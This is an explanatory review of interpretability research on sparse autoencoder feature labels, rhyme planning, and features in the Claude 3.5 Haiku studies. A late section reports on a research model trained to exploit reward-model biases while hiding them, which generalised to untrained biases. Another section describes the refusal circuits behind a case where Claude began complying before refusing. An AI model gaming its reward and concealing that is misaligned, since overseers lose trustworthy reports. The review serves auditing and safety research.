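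Feature 6510 does not fire on "short", although Gemma can identify the word's first letter. Feature 1085 fires instead and, judging by its examples, responds to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT". The researchers compared feature 1085 with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter from the model's activations. Feature 1085 points only about a fifth as much in the probe's "starts with S" direction as 6510 does. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as 6510 does on other S-words, so it adds roughly as much of that direction.

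The researchers then removed features one at a time and compared the score for the correct letter with the average score for the other 25. For the word "short", removing feature 1085 lowered the correct letter's relative score far more than removing any other feature. Once they had taken the "starts with S" direction out of feature 1085, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect, so the model was using that direction to answer "S".

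Chanin and colleagues use the term "feature absorption" for when a specific feature takes over the role of a general one, and the general feature stops firing in exactly the cases the specific feature covers.

### Why training produces the exceptions

SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, and absorption reduces activity at no cost in accuracy. The argument takes only a few lines. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Every "short" also starts with S, so its activation is s + t. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the degree of absorption:

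- The "starts with S" feature reads s − δt and writes s.
- The "short" feature reads t and writes t + δs.

On the word "short", the first of these fires at (s − δt)·(s + t) = 1 − δ and the "short" feature fires at t·(s + t) = 1. The SAE's output is then

(1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t

which is correct for every value of δ. But the total activity is 2 − δ, so the penalty is smallest at δ = 1, when the "starts with S" feature does not fire at all.

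The effect also appeared when the researchers trained a tiny SAE on data with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned an accurate feature for each. When the researchers changed the data so one concept occurred only with a more common one, the rarer concept's feature absorbed the common concept's direction.

Absorption can occur even when the overlap is imperfect. In another run, the rarer concept occurred without the common one 5% of the time. The common concept's feature still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.00. An analyst who only checks whether a feature is active would miss this drop.

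### How common absorption is

To count cases of absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues first collected all the features that detect a given letter. A letter can have several such features. In one SAE, "L" had separate ones for upper and lower case. They then looked for words on which none of these features fired but the probe still found the right letter. A word counted as absorbed if removing one particular feature hurt the answer by at least 1.0 more than removing any other, and if that feature pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

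"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and others trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It plots the rate by layer, letter and type of SAE instead of giving one overall figure. The rate varied widely between letters. It was higher in SAEs with more features and in those that allow fewer features to be active at once, but changing these settings did not get rid of absorption.

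The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it misses words where several features share the absorbed role or where the main feature still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then attention has moved information about the letter to the end of the prompt, so removing a feature at the word itself changes little.

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a revised measure by Karvonen and colleagues, which checks how much each feature contributes to the probe's direction without removing anything. The measure can therefore be used at every layer of the model, but it no longer provides direct evidence that the model uses the absorbing feature.

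*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still lists absorption among the limitations of current SAEs. It notes that only the reconstruction part of the training objective is directly tied to the model's behaviour, not the sparsity part, which drives absorption.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when a related kind of absorption becomes the cheapest option. In their version the general feature takes over: "fruit" replaces "apple", "banana" and "pear". If k specific concepts are present at once, α measures how far each departs from the shared direction, and λ is the penalty per active feature, then the shared feature is cheaper when

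λ > α²k/(k − 1)

The formula matches a simple comparison in which separate features add kλ to the loss, while the shared feature adds λ plus an error of α²k. With three fruits and α = 0.5, the switch comes at λ = 0.375. On synthetic data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings. Designers can use it to work out which penalties to avoid if they know k and α, but they generally don't for a real model. The formula also doesn't cover cases like "short", where the specific feature replaces the general one.

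### A gap at the node a circuit depends on

Gemma's feature 6510 appears in the spelling circuit for many S-words, but its activation is zero on a prompt about "short". All its outgoing edges, computed as aₛ × wₛₜ, are therefore zero, as is its node influence, so the feature would be missing from that prompt's graph. To someone who had studied only the other S-words, "starts with S" would look like an accurate label. Top-activating examples could not reveal the exception because they only show where a feature fires.

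The graph would instead show a path from "short" to the answer "S". The model's activations contain the "starts with S" direction both for "short" and for other words that start with S, but the SAE divides up the activations differently in the two cases. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model has memorised the first letter of "short" but uses a general letter feature for other words.

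The label "starts with S" is too broad for feature 6510, and "short" is too narrow for feature 1085, which also encodes the first letter. Correcting only the label of 6510 would explain why that feature is missing but not how the model gets the answer.

Edits based on such labels can fail in the same way. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter Gemma named for a word by switching off the feature for the true letter and switching on the feature for another. In the best SAEs the edit worked well on average, but it worked completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off a feature that is already at zero does nothing.

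The "Texas" step in the Dallas example could have a similar gap. If the feature for another Texan city had absorbed the "Texas" direction, the graph for that city would show a direct path to "Austin". An analyst would conclude that the model had memorised the answer, even though it had represented the state. Chanin and colleagues tested only SAEs, but training also pushes transcoders to use few features at a time, so absorption could happen in them too.

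In SHIFT, a feature correctly labeled "nursing" could also carry part of the direction for "woman" if the two usually occur together in the SAE's training text. Keeping that feature would then keep some gender information. The gender scores of 52.0% and 52.4% after retraining suggest that little gender information was left.

### Testing whether labels predict the effect of an edit

When absorption occurs, the text that activates a feature is a poor guide to what the feature contributes. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tested more generally whether labels based on when features fire can guide edits to the model. It used the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where each prompt has three known attributes: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which name comes first.

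As a benchmark, they built features whose labels are correct by definition. The feature for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where this is true, minus the average over all prompts. To change the indirect object from John to Mary, they subtracted the John feature and added the Mary feature.

The researchers used F1 to score candidate labels for SAE features, such as "the indirect object is Mary". They then edited activations using the labels, removing the active feature that best matched the old value and adding the one that best matched the new value. They also made edits without labels, choosing whichever features brought the activation closest to the one from a real prompt with the new value. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same next word as it did with the real activation. They also tracked how much of the original activation each edit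 removed, since replacing all of it would succeed trivially.

The results depended heavily on the SAE's training data. In SAEs trained only on prompts from this task, edits by label did not do much worse than edits without labels. In separate tests on these SAEs, keeping only the features with an F1 score of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing those features often destroyed much of it. So on this narrow task, labels based on when features fire were a reasonable guide to what the features do.

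SAEs trained on general web text, the kind that circuit studies normally use, did much worse. Many of their features had labels with high F1 scores, but Makelov and colleagues had to change a large number of them to get a noticeable effect. The labels don't fully explain this, because edits made without labels also worked poorly in these SAEs. Even so, a label that accurately described when a feature fired did not guarantee that changing the feature would change the answer.

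They also found that the SAE features mostly left out information about the subject's name. One name-mover head uses both the subject's name and the indirect object's name to compute where to attend, and removing either name from the input to that step changed the logit difference by about 0.5. The SAEs trained on this task learned a reasonably matching feature for up to 85% of indirect-object names but at most 10% of subject names. The indirect-object information was slightly larger in magnitude, and when the researchers shrank it, more features for subject names appeared. An analyst relying on the labeled features would find almost no sign of the subject's name at this point in the circuit, although the model's answer depends on it.

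## Whether the "rabbit" features are a plan, 2025 to 2026

The labels so far described what a feature responds to or which words it promotes. "Planned word" also implies that the model has picked a word before it reaches that word's position in the text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues gave this label to features that are active when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet.

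Nobody has replaced the label since, but it can be interpreted in more than one way. Five later papers tested the published account, all on open models, because outside researchers have no access to Claude's features. Their results range from clear support to no support.

### Features on the line break

The prompt contains a request for a rhyming couplet and the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that the model improvises, writing the second line without choosing its last word in advance. When it reached that word, its features for sound and its features for meaning would together favour "rabbit".

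Tracing "rabbit" back through the attribution graph showed important parts of the circuit on the line break between the two lines. The line break is its own token, so the model has activations there before it starts the second line. Features on the word "it" activate features for rhymes in "eet", "it" and "et". These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit", which feed into 'say "rabbit"' features just before the final word.

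The meaning of this graph depends on how the features in the middle are labeled. If they stand for the sound "-it", they are no evidence of a plan, because an improvising model also has to keep track of the sound it needs to match. If they stand for things people associate with carrots, the model is representing a topic, and "rabbit" may come out of that topic later. They are evidence of a plan only if they stand for "rabbit" as a possible ending. The edges and the node influence are the same in all three cases.

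Top-activating examples can't show whether a feature is a plan either. A comparable "green" feature from another poem fires on the word "green" in various contexts, including misspellings. These examples support the label "green" but don't show planning. The "planned" part of the label comes from where the feature is active and what happens when someone changes it.

Lindsey and colleagues therefore intervened on Claude itself, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and switching on "green" at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. They also injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began with the moon casting "its gentle light". With "green" injected, the next line was "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it was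 "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

The researchers traced the word "like" in "like a starving rabbit" to see whether the "rabbit" features also affect the words before the rhyme. They found that these features feed into others that are active before comparisons such as "like a". With "rabbit" suppressed, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has neither the rabbit nor the comparison.

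"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found planned-word features in only about half of the poems it investigated. The transcoder may lack features for some words, or Claude may not always plan.

### Conditions for calling a feature a plan

The Claude study has no formal definition of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, supply one that builds on it (Ameisen worked on both papers). A representation counts as a plan for a word or concept t if it meets two conditions:

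1. Forward planning: it causes the model to output t at some later point, beyond the very next token.
2. Backward planning: it causes the model to write a context that prepares for t.

The second condition excludes many features that merely anticipate a word. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model would write the word in between, "is", whatever the capital was, so Hanna and Ameisen would not call this a plan.

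They also reject a weaker standard from earlier studies, which trained a probe to read a future word from the model's activations. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict several steps ahead, though counting by twos requires no planning.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, had already turned similar conditions into a largely automatic test for SAE features. Suppose the model is about to write the token yₙ, and yₘ is a token it will write later. A feature active at an earlier position t is a plan for yₘ if it passes two checks:

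- Future-token encoding: yₘ is among the K tokens that the feature promotes most.
- Precursor influence: if researchers subtract a multiple of the feature's direction at position t and let the model write on from there, yₙ changes, at least one token between yₙ and yₘ changes, and yₘ disappears from the output.

Nainani and colleagues count a feature as improvisation if it promotes yₘ but matters only immediately before yₘ. They leave a case undecided if yₘ already occurs in the prompt or if the intervention reduces the output to nonsense.

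On the carrot couplet, Claude's "rabbit" features seem to satisfy both sets of conditions. Suppressing them changed "like" as well as "rabbit".

### Plans a few words long

The open models gave the clearest positive results on tasks much shorter than a line of verse. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using a separate transcoder for each layer rather than cross-layer transcoders. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly, the model has to write "an" before "accountant".

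The 14B model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". The graphs contain features for "accountant" that feed into features promoting "an". Setting these planning features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five on examples the models had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models, which often fail the task.

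A feature for "accountant" might promote "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. To check this, the researchers changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed, and the effects were much weaker. This means the planning features act partly through the intermediate features, as the graph suggests. The label "planned word" still fits here, although the model plans only one word past the article. In a separate steering experiment, however, the same features often made the models write the planned word but seldom the article before it, which fits this explanation less well.

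Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in 60 basic Python tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solves. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left 36 unclassified. In one task, the model has to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Before the model writes the comma that introduces the sorting rule, a feature already promotes "1". When that feature is suppressed, the model closes the bracket without writing the comma or the rule.

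The division into planning and improvisation tasks does seem to reflect a real difference. Without instruction tuning, Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks.

But at least one of the "plan" labels is doubtful. Another task asks for the nth tetrahedral number, whose formula contains the factor (n + 2). The earliest feature that passes as a plan for this "2" is in the first layer, on the word "find" in the instructions. The model processes text from left to right, so at "find" it has not yet reached the words that specify what to find. A feature there may promote "2", and removing it may spoil the answer, but it can't be a plan for this formula. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that some features pass both checks although only one of the ten tokens they promote most is related to the task.

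### A rhyme sound in place of a word

Gemma-2-2B was also given the carrot couplet. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes about as well as Claude's line, but Nainani and colleagues found no features that passed both checks. They then examined by hand the roughly 26,000 features in the circuit for "habit". Some respond to sounds such as "et" and others to compulsion, as in "must" and "had to grab". The features that promote "habit" matter only at the last word. This is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected from Claude, and the label "planned word" does not fit this model's features.

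Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Their main experiments need no auxiliary network. They collected first lines for ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing", with 85 lines per family for calculating averages and 20 for testing. To turn one rhyme into another, they computed

steering vector = 1.5 × (mean activation for the new rhyme − mean activation for the old rhyme)

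at one layer and one token, and added the vector at the same place while the model read a new first line. When they did this on the last word of the first line, it worked in every model. In most of them, the second line ended in the new rhyme about as often as an unsteered line ended in the old one.

But a rhyme family is less specific than a word. In a further experiment, Maar and colleagues steered two models at the line break after a line ending in "tight", trying to make them choose between "night" and "light". Steering shifted the probability of a given word by at most 20 percent in Gemma2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma3 27B, less than it did for whole rhyme families. For these models, the evidence supports the label "planned rhyme", which is a weaker claim than "planned word". Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models such as Claude.

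They also describe an SAE feature in Gemma2 9B that fires on words rhyming with "night". It also fires on the line break after the first line of a couplet, before the rhyme appears, but not on the line break after the second. Steering at the first line break with the difference between this feature and one for "-eep" rhymes produced the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts. Its position and its effect on the last word make this feature as good a candidate for "planned word" as Claude's "rabbit", but it responds to a sound rather than a particular word, so position and effect are not enough to establish the label.

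Hanna and Ameisen also found features for sounds when they traced couplets in Qwen-3. At the end of the first line, the larger models activate features for the vowel and final consonant of the rhyme, such as "-ai-" and "-d" after "stayed". They show little sign of a plan when they begin the second line. Towards its end, "near end of line" features activate and cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line, which brings the sound features forward. When the researchers switched on the "near end of line" features early, the models produced a rhyme more than two words too soon. So these models store the rhyme's sound at the end of the first line but generally don't look for a rhyming word until near the end of the second.

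### How early the rhyme affects the line

A stored sound could still influence the whole second line. Maar and colleagues tested this by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in the missing word. If the rhyme had influenced the earlier words in the line, the model should tend to supply a rhyming word even though nothing in the remaining text shows that it is a poem. All 23 models did so more often than chance. When a line had been steered toward a new rhyme, the models supplied words with that rhyme at a similar rate, so steering had changed more than the last word.

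Hanna and Ameisen came to a more negative conclusion. They suppressed the sound features for the original rhyme and amplified those for a new one. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with around 60% for ordinary rhyming by the 14B model. This is evidence of forward planning.

To test backward planning, they removed the last word from both the steered line and the original line, then had the model complete each one while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the model had planned the steered line around the new rhyme, that line should have made the rhyme easier to reach. But the model reached it about equally often from either line. The 8B and 14B models tended to reach it slightly more often from the steered line, which is weak evidence of backward planning at best.

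The two results are easier to reconcile when we consider the distance. In one of Maar and colleagues' examples, Gemma2 9B ended a line about a bird's wing with "where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it ended the line with "bathed in a golden light". "Light" is a likely word after "golden" even outside a poem, so the example would count as backward planning even if the model had started preparing for the rhyme only a few words before.

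Other findings place the effect near the end of the line. In four couplets from Gemma2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect. They attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually matter only towards the end of the second. Hanna and Ameisen found that in the larger Qwen models, a minority of couplets involve features for a specific word, such as one for "night" that is active before the model writes "in the night". When they used these features to steer ordinary prose, the models sometimes produced a whole fitting phrase. The label "planned word" may be accurate for those features over a span of a few words.

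### Whether the line break matters in other models

A large part of the argument for planning in Claude was that the "rabbit" features were active at the line break. Most open models don't seem to use the line break in the same way. Maar and colleagues could steer every model they tested at the last word of the first line, but at the line break they found a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

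Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what the line break contains with what the model uses. They trained linear probes to predict the final word of a couplet from activations at different positions. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the line break predicted it clearly better than the first word of the second line did. They then took two prompts with different rhymes, copied the activations at one position from one run into the other, and counted how often the second line switched rhyme. Copying all layers at once gave the following results for three large models and one smaller Gemma:

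| Model | Switched after copying the last word | Switched after copying the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Around layer 30 of 62, control of the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between this model and the others is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

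An analyst who found a rhyme feature on the line break in Qwen3-32B could easily label it "planned rhyme". The label would correctly describe what the feature contains, but the model would be taking the rhyme from somewhere else. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the experiment tested for a rhyme family, not a particular word.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) is the most direct attempt to repeat Anthropic's location test. It covers four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters with public cross-layer transcoders. Without attribution graphs for these transcoders, Jacopin picked features by the words they promote, which favours output features of the "say X" type.

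As in Claude, steering worked at only one position, but here that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, right before the rhyme word. Steering at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. Steering with random features also had its largest effect at the end of the prompt, though that effect was much smaller, so a peak at a single position does not by itself indicate planning.

Jacopin then steered at the line break, ending the prompt there so that the model had to write the whole last line of a four-line poem. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 attempts. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with the original poem.

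At first the experiment still seemed to show a small effect on the rhyme. Lines ending in the new rhyme family rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. But some of these lines only repeated the injected word, "around", or opened with it and then rhymed with it. Among lines that did not contain the word, the count fell from 17 to 0. Without this recount, which Jacopin had not planned in advance, the feature might have been labeled "planned rhyme" because of an effect on the next word.

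Jacopin's last test on Gemma 2 2B did not use features. Jacopin copied the model's whole state at the line break, at every layer, from a poem that differed only in the last word of its third line. The rhyme changed to the other poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without copying, and the difference was not significant. Jacopin treats these results as a limit on how widely the Claude finding applies, not as a refutation of it, and estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times as large as these models.

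### The case for and against the label in Claude

The evidence for the label "planned word" comes from Anthropic's own interventions, which rule out several simpler labels. Suppressing the "rabbit" features shifted the line towards ending in "habit", although a feature for the sound the two words share should support both. The injected features also produced endings that didn't rhyme, such as "green" after "light", and a sound feature like the one in Gemma2 9B would not do that.

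The label "say green" doesn't fit the injected feature either. An output feature should work best immediately before the word it promotes, as Jacopin's did, but steering Claude at that position had no effect. An association with carrots could explain "rabbit" but not "habit", and in the graph both get their input from rhyme features.

The hardest alternative to exclude is that the "rabbit" features on the line break represent a topic rather than a planned word. If they do, the model will tend to write a line about a rabbit, and suppressing the features would remove the comparison as well as the animal. One of the successful "rabbit" injections that Lindsey and colleagues list produced a line ending in "like a timid hare", which fits a feature for the animal better than one for the word.

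One argument against the topic interpretation is that a topic could come up anywhere in the line, but the injected words came at the end in 70% of cases. "Green" is especially strong evidence because it usually comes before a noun and rarely ends a line unless the writer has arranged it. A count of how often the injected words appeared earlier in the line would strengthen the comparison.

"Planned" may also be slightly too strong. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" are both active at the line break, so Claude has two candidates and may not have settled on either. "Candidate ending" would be more accurate and would still imply that the model looks ahead.

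The bigger weakness is the result's limited scope. The location test used one couplet, and Jacopin notes that the paper gives no steering strengths, which makes the test hard to repeat. The injections covered 25 poems, but they show what Claude does when someone supplies an ending, not how often it picks one itself. For the carrot couplet, the best available explanation is that Claude considered an ending in advance. In the half of the poems where the researchers found no features for an upcoming ending, Claude may have used a stored sound to rhyme, as the Qwen models do.

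## Other features reinterpreted in the Claude 3.5 Haiku studies, 2025

Other conclusions in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, besides the one about the "rabbit" features, also depend on how features are labeled. Before publication, Lindsey and colleagues widened the label of an addition feature, separated features for a dangerous topic from features for a dangerous request, and interpreted a feature that fired in every dialogue they tried. They also questioned the label of a group of features that seemed to indicate whether Claude knows an answer, and researchers working on open models have since tested similar labels.

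### Adding 6 and 9 in a journal citation

Anthropic's researchers had already relabeled one addition feature from "the sum ends in 5" to "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", after plotting its activity on 10,000 sums. In the graph for 36 + 59, this feature helps work out the last digit. A parallel path estimates the size of the answer, using features such as "the sum is near 92". Together the two paths give 95.

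The plots used only prompts of the form "calc: 36+59=", so an analyst relying on them would conclude that the feature helps Claude handle arithmetic prompts. But the feature was also active in quite different, ordinary text, such as a table of astronomical measurements with start and end times. Earlier periods in the table had lasted 38 to 39 minutes and the latest began at minute 6, so it would probably end at minute 45. Another example was a business table in which costs rose by about $9,000 a month, from $26,880 to $35,820.

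The feature also fired on academic citations, including "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995", where 36 is the volume number. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and it publishes one volume a year, so

year = 1959 + volume number = 1959 + 36 = 1995

The 6 comes from the volume number and the 9 from 1959, a year that does not appear in the citation. The citation's graph contains five features from the simple arithmetic graphs. These features combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

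When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the 6 + 9 feature, the predicted year changed. When they swapped in a 9 + 9 feature, the prediction went from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

Suppressing the 6-plus-9 feature affected the output mainly through the features for the sum, with only a weak direct effect. This counts against interpreting the feature as "say a number ending in 5", which would also fit the result of the swap alone. Related features also contribute to answers other than the sum they represent. On the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push Claude towards saying 9, but they also feed the steps that lead to the right answer, 27.

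The explanation of 36 + 59 did not change. The feature's label widened from a step in arithmetic prompts to addition wherever the text requires it, and the conclusion about how general the mechanism is widened too. The evidence for that generality comes mostly from reading examples, in which the authors "often" found a reason to add 6 and 9, though they also tested the feature's causal role on the citation.

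*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku judges whether 18 + 5 = 23 is correct. It found no clear evidence that the model first computes the sum. Instead, a feature for numbers 5 apart is active on "23", and certain attention heads match it with the features for "5". Claude may therefore check a sum without using its addition features, so saying that it uses them "wherever the text calls for it" may be slightly too broad.

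The "lookup table" part of this feature's label is also in doubt. Lindsey and colleagues use that term and conclude that Claude has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers. In their joint review of August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in a model. They cite evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs of the same task show lookup-table features.

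A simplified version of this for the last digit is a dial with ten marks, 36 degrees apart. The digit 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, or 180 after a full turn, which is the mark for 5. Two nines give 648 degrees, or 288 after a full turn, which is the mark for 8. So the dial also predicts 1995 before the swap and 1998 after it. A transcoder trained to keep few features active could split this dial into a hundred separate cases, one for each pair of digits, and each would look like an entry in a table.

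Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, found similarly narrow features in GPT-2. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. One feature that helped was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11. The review attributes this narrowness largely to training that rewards sparse transcoders. "6 plus 9" is a fair label for the Claude feature whether the model uses a table or a dial, but the claim about memorisation depends on the words "lookup table".

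### A dangerous topic and a dangerous request

When someone asks Claude directly how to make something dangerous, features for the topic combine with features for "make" to activate features for making that thing. These activate more general "harmful request" features, which lead to a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a case where Claude itself named the topic and started to comply before refusing.

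Features for the topic were active when Claude wrote the word, and an analyst could easily have labeled them "danger" and put them in one supernode with the request features. The study would then have supported the natural reading, that Claude had recognised the request as harmful by the time it wrote the word and went along with it anyway.

But the features for harmful requests were barely active. The two most plausible candidates reached about 30% and 10% of their highest activations on the direct request. The researchers suspected that Claude had represented the topic without connecting it to the fact that the user wanted instructions. They tested this by steering each kind of feature on the word Claude had just written:

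| Features activated | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|
| The dangerous topic in general | Probability rose from negligible to 6% at most |
| Making the dangerous thing | "Harmful request" features became active, and Claude could refuse immediately |

With separate labels, the explanation changes from the model recognising a danger but not acting on it to the model not yet recognising the request. More training on the final refusal step would do little to fix this, because the features that trigger that step are hardly active.

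The features being compared differ in more than their labels. The topic features came from early layers, and depth alone may affect how much steering can do. The request feature also needed 10 times the activation it reached later in the same response. Still, the researchers tried a range of strengths for the topic features, and none made refusal the most likely outcome.

Lindsey and colleagues also found this separation when they traced connections across many prompts. Features for specific harmful concepts, active mostly in ordinary text, fed into general "harmful request" features, active mostly in dialogues. The researchers suggest that training Claude as an assistant connected the first kind to the second. Transcoders trained only on ordinary text had very few refusal features.

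This finding led Lindsey and colleagues to question a label from earlier research. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues had identified a single direction that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, and they named it for refusal. Lindsey and colleagues think such directions may represent harm in general rather than refusal. They leave the question open because Claude's safety training may be stronger than that of the models in the earlier work, which would also explain why they had to intervene further upstream.

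The Claude graphs could not show why the topic and the request stayed separate. The researchers suspect a failure of attention, which the graphs freeze, and steering the request feature produced a refusal only when they let attention change. Kamath and colleagues later developed a way to break down an attention head's choices. Leaving out bias and error terms, the score that decides how much one position attends to another is

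score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢ · W vⱼ)

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of features at the attending and attended positions, vᵢ and vⱼ are their directions, and W is a matrix belonging to the head. Each term belongs to a pair of features, so an analyst can see which pairs attract attention and which repel it. Kamath and colleagues did not return to the refusal case. Their method could show whether the topic and request features ever form a strong pair, but the explanation would then depend on two labels per term instead of one.

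### A feature that fires in every dialogue

For research on hidden goals, Sam Marks and Johannes Treutlein had developed a language model that exploits the biases of reward models, the systems that score its answers during training. The model learned about these biases from fictional documents describing a study at Oxford. Further training rewarded it for exploiting some of them, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and penalised it for mentioning them. It then also began to exploit biases that the documents described but that it had not been trained to exploit.

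Lindsey and colleagues trained a 10-million-feature transcoder on this model, using ordinary text and the fictional documents but no dialogues. One feature fired almost only on passages about the study or the biases it describes. On that evidence, "reward-model biases" was an accurate label.

They then ran the model on 100 short questions and statements, first as dialogues between a human and an assistant and then as plain text. The feature fired on all 100 dialogues but only one plain prompt, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. That exception fits the label, because one of the biases concerns poems. Five other features that seemed related to the biases were active on 19% to 100% of the dialogues and at most 3% of the plain prompts.

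Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model is "thinking" about the biases whenever it acts as the assistant. They believe training tied the concept of reward-model biases to the assistant character, and that the model acts on this concept whenever the conversation allows.

A rival reading is that training changed the feature's role, so that it now partly marks the dialogue format. If it were used to detect dialogues, it would be right on 199 of the 200 prompts. Within dialogues it is always active, so its activity doesn't indicate whether any bias is relevant. In the graphs, features for dialogue format activate it directly, but that connection should appear under either reading.

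The researchers also suppressed the bias-related features as a group in three example conversations, which between them show four of the model's habits:

| Habit | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about its own poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advising the user to call 9-1-1 after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Advising the user to vote after the same question | 56% | 0% |
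| Naming chocolate as the best soup ingredient | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

Training had rewarded the biases in the last two rows, while the added verse and the 9-1-1 advice come only from the documents. The results show that the group helps cause the habits and is not just an inactive leftover from reading about the study, but they don't establish what the labeled feature represents. If it represented only "this is a dialogue" and training had connected that signal to the habits, suppressing it would reduce them too. The researchers also suppressed the whole group, so much of the effect could have come from other features.

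The best argument for the paper's interpretation is that training never rewarded the added verse or the 9-1-1 advice. Something must therefore connect these habits to the documents, and a signal for dialogue format alone could not. "Dialogue format" is thus an unlikely label for the group of features as a whole, though an individual feature could still carry mostly format while others carry the content.

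Activating only the labeled feature in plain text would help separate the two readings. If the model began to write about the biases or act on them, that would support the original label. If it began to write as though answering a user, the feature would be closer to a format marker. Measuring whether the feature fires more strongly in dialogues where a bias applies would also help, since a count of active prompts cannot show this.

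Lindsey and colleagues propose that auditors find a model's most ingrained traits by looking for features that are tied to dialogues in this way. The search would find the same candidates under either reading, but an auditor who reported that the model has its hidden goal in mind in every conversation would be relying on the first reading.

The chocolate example also shows how much a correct label can leave out. The features for reward-model biases promote "chocolate" only weakly. Features for concepts such as herbs and aromatics, which should be unrelated to chocolate, promote it more strongly. The paper tentatively suggests that training made chocolate part of how the model processes recipes in general, so an analyst who read only the bias-labeled part of the graph would miss most of the cause.

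### Known answers and familiar names

Features that are active by default also appear in the circuit that determines whether Claude answers a factual question. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologises and says it has no record of this person. In the graph for the first word of the apology, sports features favour naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. In the text examples, the "can't answer" features fire when an assistant questions a premise or lacks the information it needs.

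Features for dialogue format activate the "can't answer" features directly, which suggests that Claude declines by default. "Unknown name" features add to this activation. When the question is about Michael Jordan, "known answer" and "known entity" features suppress the refusal, and Claude answers "Basketball".

Most of the interventions supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features made Claude assign Batkin a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them sometimes changed its answers about Jordan to "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features on the question about Jordan was not enough to make Claude refuse.

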